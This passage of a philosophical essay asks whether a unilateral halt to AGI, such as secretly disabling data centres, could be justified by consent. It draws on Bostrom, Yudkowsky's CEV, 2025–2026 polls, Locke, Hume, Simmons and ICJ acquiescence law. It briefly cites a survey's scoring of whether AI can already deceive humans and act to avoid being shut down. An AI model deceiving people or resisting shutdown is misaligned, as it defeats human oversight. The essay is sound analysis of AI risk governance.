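Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. An actor who halted development earlier would lose the chance to study it. But the developer must be able to pause at the critical moment, and Bostrom concedes that competition might leave it little room to do so. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for thinking that restraint by the leading developer is not enough.

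Bostrom also finds that people's interests conflict. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want AGI sooner than those who are comfortable and healthy, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a reason to doubt that a small group can speak for humanity. Bostrom notes that if those who control the timing are never very old or very sick, they might keep postponing the launch, each time for reasons that suit them.

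But an action can serve people's interests without their agreeing to it. Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for speeding it up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He evidently thinks the danger is greater than many people do, but someone could accept Bostrom's estimates and still refuse the gamble for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom acknowledges such motives and says that people's preferences may not match the interests he calculates.

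### What wiser people would want

People might disagree less if they were better informed and closer to their own ideals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an ambitious version of this idea as the initial goal for a superintelligent AI. It defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and leave options open where they do not.

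Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we ask what sort of AI he would want built. He would need years of education to answer, and might become a different person in the process. Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability in what Fred would come to want, "muddle" is contradiction among his wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

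Coherence in this sense depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also thought that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although before he finished the essay he had begun to doubt that this rule belonged in the AI's starting instructions. Defenders of a halt might welcome the rule, since a halt prevents something, but the agreement required increases with how much of the future they want to rule out. Preventing an AI from killing everyone rules out a fairly narrow set of futures. A ban on all AGI also rules out futures in which AGI cures the sick man, so it would need much broader agreement.

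Yudkowsky warned people against using such extrapolations on each other. He argued that our guesses are too unreliable and that we are too inclined to interfere with other people for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real will while Fred protests. Yudkowsky had different precautions in mind for an AI that could examine Fred's mind in detail. A government or company that halts AGI cannot examine eight billion minds that way, and many of the people it would overrule have already heard the argument for a halt.

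Even the ideal version leaves some choices to its designers. Yudkowsky would start from the people alive today and let their combined volition decide whether to include, for instance, chimpanzees. He suspected most people would want to raise infants into ordinary adults, whatever an extrapolation of the infants' own minds might show. He also admitted that handing a decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting rules might lead to different stable answers.

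Sobel (1994) had raised a deeper difficulty ten years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. On these accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Sobel argued that this is unworkable. Perhaps some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. If she forgot each life before trying the next, and then remembered them all at once, she might judge them quite differently from how they felt at the time, or go mad. Her views might also change over time, leaving several fully informed versions of her who disagree.

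Connie Rosati objected that a person might not care what her ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, gives the example of a tactless man whose adviser must feel the hurt the man causes his friends to understand it. The man lacks that sympathy, so the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to him. Rosati also doubted that anyone could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have enough personality to prefer one. Norlin replies that she doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. He adds that her objections apply to accounts that require complete information, and might not apply to one that requires only what the person is capable of knowing.

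These doubts apply directly to V, because V compares an ordinary life with one that might last 1,400 years in an unfamiliar world, and nobody has lived both. Coherent extrapolated volition may withstand some of the objections, because an AI needs only a usable guide to what people value and could let several versions of a person bargain with each other. But different ways of running the negotiation could produce different values of V. If the actor uses Norlin's more modest standard, it has to consult people much as they are, including their disagreements.

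Soares wants the actor to settle as few of these questions as possible. If a small group has to intervene, he argues, it should end the immediate danger and then pass the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He does not want the group to lock in its own opinions, or even those of everyone now alive, just as he would not want the Romans to have fixed their morals for all time. People would then have to agree to much less, because they can keep the question open without sharing a view of the good future. But the group would still decide when the danger was over and which process to trust. The delay would also deprive some people of their only chance to see that future.

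### A shared interest in survival

Nearly everyone needs to be alive to get what they want, whether to raise children, serve God or finish a novel. People with very different values could therefore agree to a halt that saved their lives, without anyone having to idealize those values first. As Yudkowsky remarks, even his hypothetical Fred, who knows nothing about paperclips or solar systems, would not want anyone to build an AI that turned solar systems into paperclips.

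This is a good reply if catastrophe is nearly certain, which is roughly the situation *AGI Ruin* describes. As p approaches 1, (1 − p)V approaches 0 whatever V is, so the teacher and the sick man both accept the halt. At p = 0.95, though, Bostrom's average person, with a V of 35, would refuse if he maximised expected years of life, and accept if he used the cautious r(x) = x². At 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, an expected-utility maximiser accepts a permanent halt only if her V is below about 1.11, so she refuses if she expects AGI to make life even an eighth better.

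The sick man wants to survive too, which is why he wants AGI. The halt removes one threat to his life but leaves his illness, which is more familiar and perhaps more urgent. His interest coincides with the teacher's only if AGI is likely to kill him before his illness does, or if the halt would end soon enough for AGI to help him. Wanting to survive also gives people no reason to prefer a halt that one company imposes by force if a treaty would keep them alive just as well.

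People can agree to a halt for different reasons, which widens its potential support. Scher and colleagues expect some people to back one because they fear mass unemployment, war or the misuse of AI, even if they are not worried about AI taking over. But people's reasons affect how long they want a halt to last. A safety researcher may want to resume development as soon as someone can show that AGI is safe. A translator who supports the halt to protect her job would then have more to fear from AGI, because nothing would stop companies from using it to replace her.

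## What surveys say about agreement to a halt

An actor could ask people whether they would agree to a halt. Pollsters have asked Americans similar questions since 2023, and most respondents want AI companies to slow down or wait. The share who want the companies to stop depends a good deal on which other answers the poll offers.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a conditional prohibition that Scher and colleagues quote. The early signatories were an odd mixture that included five Nobel laureates and the people named in the title of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. But people who disagree with a petition don't sign it, so even tens of thousands of signatures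 cannot show how common a view is.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises an online survey of 2,000 American adults, which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. In answer to a separate question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

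The first 64% combines two groups. Transformer reported that 30% of respondents wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Both groups might welcome a halt this year, but the second would expect it to end. Support was weaker for halting expert-level AI, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. For this kind of AI, 40% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety and only 17% wanted a permanent ban.

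Many respondents also saw benefits that would be lost under a halt. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

FLI's leaders overstated these results. Only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). His 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity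 if this is OK", and added, "We did". FLI had surveyed 2,000 Americans, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population.

### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Yes-or-no questions about a pause have produced similar majorities for years. About 60% of Americans supported FLI's call for a six-month pause in 2023, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that two thirds of respondents favoured such a pause in the summer of 2025. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, as did 63% of Republicans.

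Some of those supporters may not have realised how much the bill would ban. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "superintelligence" includes systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI. In a Bryson Gillette survey later the same month, the term meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% of voters opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

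People who could choose something milder than a stop often did. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked people which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to their own thinking. Of those asked, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The headline conclusion of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many of Quinnipiac's 47% would presumably have accepted a pause if the only other answer had been no.

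Other pollsters have asked about speed without proposing a policy. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of respondents said development was too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll from the previous month in which half of voters said the same. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in March, but 15% of its respondents were not sure. The three answers AP-NORC reported add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as having no opinion. Some of the difference between 57% and 64% may therefore come from undecided people who had to choose an answer.

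| Poll | People asked | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults | 30 July–4 August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | 29 September–5 October 2025 | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
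| Blue Rose Research | 6,594 people in online panels | March 2026 | The current pace of AI | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Published September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
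| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Published 30 September 2026 | What US AI companies should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | US adults | Published 8 October 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### How the alternative changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between several pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The same voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated.

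These answers are consistent if some voters prefer standards to a ban and a ban to nothing. But a campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban, and an AI company that only 21% did. AIPI found the same pattern for local data centres. Support for an identically worded ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

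AIPI also found that 82% of voters surveyed agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no competing policy or drawback. It could also describe a worldwide ban or an ordinary licensing rule, so supporters of either could agree.

Verasight's question has a different weakness. It told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, but not that other experts oppose one or what its downsides might be. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that gave a reason for each option. Eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks, and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter who wanted rapid development to get new medicines sooner could choose it only by also endorsing competition with China.

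A survey's sponsor also matters, mostly because it chooses the questions and which answers to put in the headline. FLI organised the Statement that its survey supported. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, the AI Policy Institute describes its aim as teaching people about the "urgent need" for public oversight of AI, and it has a sister organisation that lobbies. Its June survey suits that aim, since oversight was more popular than either a ban or no regulation. But the university and news organisations' polls point the same way as the campaigners' polls, so sponsorship can hardly explain the whole majority for slowing down. It may explain some of people's confidence in calling that majority a mandate for prohibition.

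### What people know when they answer

Most people who answer these questions have not studied the subject, and it is hard to say how knowing more would change their answers. Bryson Gillette scored FLI's respondents on how well they judged what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never built or built only once confirmed safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is weak evidence that informed people are more cautious, because the scored items included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Knowing that it can do both raised a respondent's score and also gave them two reasons to worry. People who scored well on a test about AI's uses in medicine might have been more hopeful.

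Other measures of knowledge suggest the opposite. Among people who called themselves advanced or expert in AI, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among those workers, so some of them must have supported both. They either interpreted the two phrases in an unusual way or agreed with whatever the pollster proposed.

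A better test would question the same people before and after they learned more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with a public event at Harvard University. One question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed that it should, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The dates and populations differ too much to show that education lowers concern, but the gap is a reason not to assume that education raises it. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also unlikely to resemble the public. Even a large change in their answers would be weak evidence about support for a halt, since a person can call the risk a global priority and want governments to address it by funding safety research.

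A deliberative poll avoids part of this problem. Its organisers question a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings and time to argue with each other and with experts, and then question them again. For a halt, the briefings would have to include the sick man's reasons for wanting AGI as well as the case for expecting catastrophe. The second set of answers would be better evidence of what informed people would agree to, although it would still come from a few hundred unelected people.

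### A preference is not permission

Suppose most residents of a street say in a survey that the council should demolish a dangerous wall. The council has a good reason to act, but a neighbour who wants to demolish the wall himself does not have the owner's permission. The residents said what they wanted the council to do, and none of them could have given the neighbour permission.

The AI polls resemble that survey. They are good evidence that most Americans dislike the present pace of development, and they count against any developer's claim that the public wants a race. They also give legislators a reason to act. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll supported a bill that Congress would have to pass and a federal regulator would carry out. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial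 Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Supporting that bill does not mean supporting a company that sabotages its rivals, and American voters cannot authorize their government to shut down laboratories in India or France.

Agreement weakens when pollsters ask who should be in charge. FLI's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed closely by national government agencies. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured independence. This is the closest of these questions to unilateral action, but it concerns regulation, so support for acting independently does not imply support for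 an action such as a cyberattack on Chinese data centres.

The actors most likely to carry out a halt would also start with little public trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI. Some of that disapproval comes from people who think he regulates too little, and a halt might win them over. Others might want a halt but not one he controls.

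A survey question about a decisive halt would have to name the actor and describe its action. A pollster might ask: "Suppose the US government could secretly disable the largest AI data centres in every country, without a vote in Congress or the agreement of other governments. It believes there is a 10% chance that AI will otherwise kill everyone. The damage would stop AGI for at least twenty years, delay some new medicines and probably kill some workers. Should it go ahead?" Respondents should also be told what else the government could do, such as negotiate a treaty, and whether anyone could reverse the decision later.

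The pollster could then give randomly chosen groups different versions of the question, replacing the United States with China or an AI company, or a 10% risk with a 90% risk. If support fell sharply when the actor changed, the original answers would have reflected trust in a government as much as a wish to stop AGI. A follow-up question could ask supporters whether they would accept the halt even if nobody consulted them first. It would be best to ask before anyone has acted, because people already living under a halt may judge it differently.

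## Tacit consent: when silence counts as agreement

Most people have never said anything about halting AGI. A defender of a halt might argue that these people agreed to it by not objecting. Governments have long relied on a similar argument, because hardly any of their citizens have expressly agreed to be governed.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeper

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Since few people ever declare such consent, Locke argues in section 119 that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory consents tacitly, and must obey its laws while doing so. Owning land counts as consent, as does renting a room for a week, travelling on the highway or, in effect, simply being "within the territories of that government".

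Locke also allowed the tacit consenter to leave by giving up his land and either joining another commonwealth or helping to found a new one in some unoccupied place. Under a worldwide halt, a researcher who wanted to work on AGI would have nowhere to go.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a person can consent tacitly only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance from birth, so they don't think they have a choice. Nor can a poor peasant easily leave if he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

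Hume called consent the best foundation a government can have, but thought it had hardly ever existed. He thought people must still obey their governments, because society could not survive otherwise. A defender of a halt could likewise argue from necessity without appealing to consent.

### Silence at a board meeting

Simmons (1979) agrees in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that Locke's argument fails, but thinks silence can sometimes be real consent. In his example, Chairman Jones announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. All the members have consented, including any who privately hate the new time, so they have given him a right to move the meeting and are obliged to come.

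Simmons sets five conditions for treating a person's silence as consent:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and she is awake and aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period in which objections are invited or plainly appropriate, and she knows how to object.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

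The first three conditions exclude silence that results from a misunderstanding, for example if a member wrongly thinks she has until Friday to reply. Simmons illustrates the other two with imagined boards. Silence would show little about whether members agreed if they could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, or if Jones were the local magistrate and always dismissed and imprisoned objectors. But a member who keeps quiet under slight pressure, for example because Jones might not give him a lift to the station, has still consented.

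These conditions are hard for any state to meet. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens allow every adult who dislikes them to leave with his property, and the philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that a clear choice of this kind could make staying count as consent. Simmons doubts this, even if the state helped poor people to move, because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take them along. Emigrating would be at least a small disaster for them.

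### Acts that only imply consent

Simmons thinks that Locke confused giving consent with doing something that merely implies it. A woman who donates to a campaign against AGI may show that she would agree to a halt if someone asked her, so her donation is evidence of hypothetical consent. A columnist who writes that only an idiot would oppose a halt has to agree to one if she is consistent. But neither woman has yet given anyone permission for a halt.

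An act can also create the same duty as consent, but for a different reason. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though he never agreed to. Simmons thinks that if Locke's traveller owes the government anything for using its roads, he owes it out of fairness or gratitude.

Simmons examines the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of such fairness. When people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. This might explain why a laboratory that is safe only because its rivals have stopped work on AGI should stop too. But Hart held that people owe this duty to the others who cooperate, so the laboratory would owe restraint to its rivals, not to the actor that shut them all down. John Rawls added that the enterprise must be just, and many opponents would deny that a halt is just.

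People also fall silent because they have given up. A man who has fought a bypass for years stops writing letters once the council has built it, because his objections can no longer change anything. The board members, by contrast, kept quiet when an objection could still have affected the meeting.

### A halt that has already happened

Suppose an actor secretly disables the world's large data centres one night and announces it the next morning. A week later, most people have said nothing.

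People's silence before a pivotal act is not tacit consent if they did not know that anyone needed their consent. This holds even if, as a defender might reply, AI safety researchers had discussed pivotal acts in public for years and few people objected. Yudkowsky was not asking the public for permission when he wrote about burning GPUs. Most people have never read him, and Critch, who had, did object.

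There was also no period for objections, because the actor kept its plan secret. Even if one began on Wednesday, the actor did not invite objections then or say who would consider them. People also could not tell when the period ended. They learned of the halt too late to prevent it, and those who protested on Wednesday could not tell whether they had a month to change the actor's mind or were already too late.

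Objecting on Wednesday might be easy in one sense, since anyone with a phone can post a complaint. But a board member who objects withholds a right that the chairman needs, whereas the actor has already done what it wanted. An engineer who wanted to reverse the halt herself would have to rebuild the data centres and then defend them against whoever disabled them.

Whether objecting would ruin the objector depends on who is acting. A democratic government might tolerate protests, while a harsher one might punish its critics and then cite their silence as approval. But even if critics were safe, their silence would not be consent, because nobody asked them while their answer could still have affected the decision.

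Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more legal reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone actually consented, and evidence can rebut it. This reading may work for a resident who has had decades to make up her mind about her government. It doesn't help much with a secret halt, because people had no opportunity to consent, and anyone who protests afterward has rebutted the presumption in her own case.

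### Announcing the halt first

A more scrupulous actor could announce its plan. Suppose a coalition of governments says in March that it will disable the largest data centres on 1 December. It explains its reasons in every major language, lets anyone object by text message, and promises not to punish anyone. A woman reads the announcement in April, understands that the coalition will treat silence as consent, and still hasn't replied by the end of November. She is in nearly the same position as the silent board member.

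The coalition still has to decide what effect an objection will have. Among eight billion people somebody will object, so if one objection is enough to cancel the plan, the halt will not happen. If the coalition will go ahead whatever people reply, the matter does not depend on people's choice, and Hume's answer to Locke applies. He made the same point about the revolution of 1688, in which a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of them accepted the change willingly, but he pointed out that the decision had not been left to them.

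The coalition might instead promise to cancel if most of those who reply object. People's answers would then affect the outcome, but a majority cannot consent for those who objected and lost. Locke argued that a majority can bind only the members of a community that each of them agreed to join, and humanity has never formed one. Jones might excuse a member who is busy on Tuesday, but the coalition could not exempt objectors from the halt, because a laboratory that was free to continue might build the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

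Someone might also keep quiet because she believes the warning and thinks a successful objection would get her killed. Simmons's condition about harmful consequences doesn't specify who must cause the harm. Read literally, it implies that the people most convinced of the danger cannot consent to the halt by silence. That seems too strict, because a patient who will die without an operation can consent to it. But her surgeon asks her to say yes rather than waiting to see if she objects. A coalition that believed its own warnings would have a similar reason to ask for an explicit answer.

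Even if the announcement of the plan reached 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would never hear of it. Some would live under governments that censored the news, and others would be in prison or too ill to follow it. Infants might hear the announcement but could not understand it. The silence of all these people would not show whether they agreed.

Edward argues in *Unintentional Consent* that a person can sometimes consent without meaning to, which Simmons considers absurd. In Edward's example, a board member is daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. The others might fairly hold him to the decision, because he could have listened and is responsible for missing the question. This is plausible for a board, whose members can be expected to pay attention at meetings. But a farmer whose government blocked the announcement is not responsible for missing it, and even a man who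 scrolled past the headline never took on a duty to read the coalition's notices. Edward also leaves room for the view that unintentional consent never creates political obligations.

A longer waiting period would inform more people, though it would also give the builders of AGI more time. Governments could object on behalf of citizens who had not heard, and international law has its own test for when a state's silence counts as acceptance. But a state's failure to object would not mean that the farmer had agreed. The coalition would have to justify the halt to him another way, perhaps by pointing to the danger or to what he would have wanted.

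### Carrying on afterwards

Suppose ten years have passed since a secret halt. The engineers have found other work, governments pay inspectors to enforce it, and nobody is rioting. A defender of the halt may say that people would not cooperate if they had not accepted it.

Hume imagines a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years with troops so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even murmurs, although the people hate that he seized power. When their old king returns with a foreign army, they welcome him joyfully. If living under a ruler amounts to consent, they consented to both. Simmons notes in *Political Obligation and Authority* that much obedience comes from fear of punishment, habit, or non-rational attachments to a community or state. In the *Second Treatise*'s chapter on conquest, Locke himself complained that many people had mistaken "the force of arms for the consent of the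 people".

People can come to obey a ruler willingly without their consent being the source of his authority. Hume argued that people first obey a new ruler out of fear. After a long time they come to believe that he has a right to rule, and they consent because of that belief. A woman who grows up under a halt might follow its rules as she follows traffic laws, without wondering whether anyone had the right to impose it.

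Some cooperation is better evidence of agreement. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent by residence is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A physicist who gives up a good job to become an inspector, knowing how the halt began, has made a similar choice. So has a government that could safely withdraw from the inspections but keeps paying for them. Both have probably accepted the halt as it now operates. But a nurse can take a job in a hospital that the city built on stolen land without agreeing to the theft. The physicist may likewise think that nobody should have imposed the halt, and she cannot accept it on anyone else's behalf.

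### Using AI products

Some people who favour building AGI make the same kind of argument, saying that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing because so many people use their products. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, replies that consent has to be informed, and that many users do not know, for example, how much energy these systems consume. Samuel adds that people often use technology because they fear falling behind at work without it, and that using one AI system is different from agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

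The point about energy is fairly weak, since people validly agree to buy many things without knowing how much electricity went into making them. The evidence of pressure is stronger. According to the magazine Dazed, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, asked teams in a leaked memo to show why AI could not do the work before requesting more resources. An employee's use of a chatbot after reading that memo reveals little about her opinion of AI.

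Many people evidently use AI without liking it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a Pew finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the use of AI. Willison (2026) recommends an essay by Nilay Patel on why AI is unpopular even as more people use ChatGPT. But their dislike doesn't prove they haven't consented, any more than the board member's dislike of Tuesday meetings does.

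Samuel's distinction between using AI and agreeing to AGI is therefore the most important part of the reply. The distinction is clearest for specialised tools such as translation software, and less clear for a general chatbot, because subscribers help to pay for research that the company hopes will lead to AGI. Still, a subscriber has agreed to buy a service. The company did not ask her whether it should build AGI, and it would not stop if she cancelled. A campaigner who accepts this answer cannot consistently claim that the subscriber consented to a halt because she kept paying for her chatbot after it stopped improving.

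## Silence of states and courts after an accomplished fact

A halt would also affect governments, and international lawyers have long had to decide what it means when a government does not object. They call silence that counts as acceptance "acquiescence". The question often comes up at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. *State Silence as Acceptance* (Azaria, 2024) reports that 84% of the Court's decisions from 2010 to 2019 considered some state's silence, compared with 20% from 1947 to 1949.

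The Court has defined acquiescence as tacit recognition through conduct "which the other party may interpret as consent". Under this definition, nobody has to prove what the silent government intended, so a state can acquiesce without meaning to. Simmons, by contrast, thinks a person cannot consent unintentionally. In 2008 the Court wrote that silence "may also speak". Azaria rejects this metaphor in *Not All State Silences 'Speak'* because acquiescence is a presumption that others draw from the silence.

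### The map of Preah Vihear

Preah Vihear is an ancient temple on a mountain ridge between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, agreed with France, which ran Cambodia's foreign relations, that the frontier there would follow the watershed. Siam lacked the means to map the border and asked French officers to do it. In 1908 France gave Siam fifty sets of the finished maps, one of which placed the temple in Cambodia. Siam's officials did not object. The interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies of each map.

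Half a century later both countries claimed the temple, and in *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) the International Court of Justice decided for Cambodia by nine votes to three. The majority relied heavily on Siam's silence. The judges agreed with Thailand that the map had no binding force when the French produced it, but they held that the circumstances called for Siam to react within a reasonable period if it disagreed, and it did not do so for many years. Thailand's own survey of 1934–35 suggested that the line was wrong, yet its survey department drew another map in 1937 with the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand complained to an international commission about several stretches of the frontier, but not the one at the temple.

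Thailand also argued that it had accepted the map by mistake. The Court rejected this argument because Thailand could have avoided the error. The map plainly marked the temple on the Cambodian side, and the Siamese officials who saw it included members of the boundary commission. The Court thus held Siam to the map because its officials could have discovered the error, which is a lower standard than informed consent.

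The majority also argued that even if Siam had not accepted the map in 1908, Thailand could no longer deny that it had, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on its apparent acceptance. Lawyers call this preclusion or estoppel. Azaria quotes the legal scholar Hugh Thirlway on how it differs from acquiescence: a party claiming acquiescence asserts that the other state did agree, while a party claiming estoppel concedes that the other state may not have agreed, but holds it to the impression it gave. Someone who tells an opponent of a halt that she has enjoyed its safety for ten years, and that others have planned their lives around it, is arguing from estoppel and not from consent.

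Percy Spender, one of the three dissenters at the International Court of Justice, thought the majority had ignored why Siam kept quiet. In 1930 Damrong visited the temple, and a French official received him there under the French flag. The majority saw this as an obvious claim to the territory, which Siam tacitly recognized by not answering it. But Damrong's daughter, who was with him, told the Court that a protest would only have given the French "an excuse to seize more territory". In reports from 1907 and 1908, French officers described the Siamese as deeply mistrustful and afraid of military action. Spender added that France had handed over the maps without a covering letter and had never asked for comments. He would have treated Siam's silence as evidence to weigh against the rest of the record.

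The majority's approach has a practical advantage, since neighbours need to know where the border is and cannot reopen the question whenever a government changes its mind. But Spender's is a more convincing account of consent. If a stronger power had just disabled a government's data centres, that government would have much the same reason to stay silent as Siam did.

### When a government is expected to object

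In March 2026 Azaria, who directs a research project on state silence at University College London, explained the modern test to a meeting of European governments' legal advisers. As Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, puts it, a state's silence has no legal meaning by itself. It can count as acceptance only if three conditions hold:

1. The circumstances call for an objection. At a minimum, another state must have made an assertive, definite and consistent claim about what the law is, and the claim must affect the silent state's rights.
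2. The silent state is in a position to react. It knows of the claim, or ought to, and nothing else prevents it from responding.
3. A reasonable time has passed since then.

These conditions affect each other. If a claim is clear and widely repeated, a court will more readily presume that other states know of it, so their silence may not need to last as long as it would for a vague claim. International courts have rarely excused a state's silence for reasons such as domestic politics, economic pressure or a wish to stay on good terms with a neighbour.

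Suppose a government disables foreign data centres and declares that any state may use force against an AI project that could kill everyone. That claim is definite, and every foreign ministry would hear of it within hours. But if the acting state's president says a week later that the real reason was stolen technology, and its ambassador mentions self-defence, a government that stays silent could be accepting any of the three claims or none. Azaria holds that silence in response to inconsistent claims does not change the law. If a company disables the data centres on its own, no state has made a legal claim, so other states have nothing to acquiesce in.

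States can remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on what their silence will mean. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally counts as having accepted another state's reservation to a treaty if it does not object within twelve months of being notified. Members of an AI treaty could adopt a similar rule for adding new types of chip to a list of controlled hardware. A member that did not object in time would be bound by a procedure it had chosen, whereas no government has agreed to have its silence treated as consent to a decisive halt.

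### Silence about the use of force

A strike on another country's data centres would probably count as a use of force. The UN Charter forbids this except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization, and states owe this duty to refrain from force to every other UN member. A member that does not protest against a breach might therefore seem to accept the attacker's new reading of the law.

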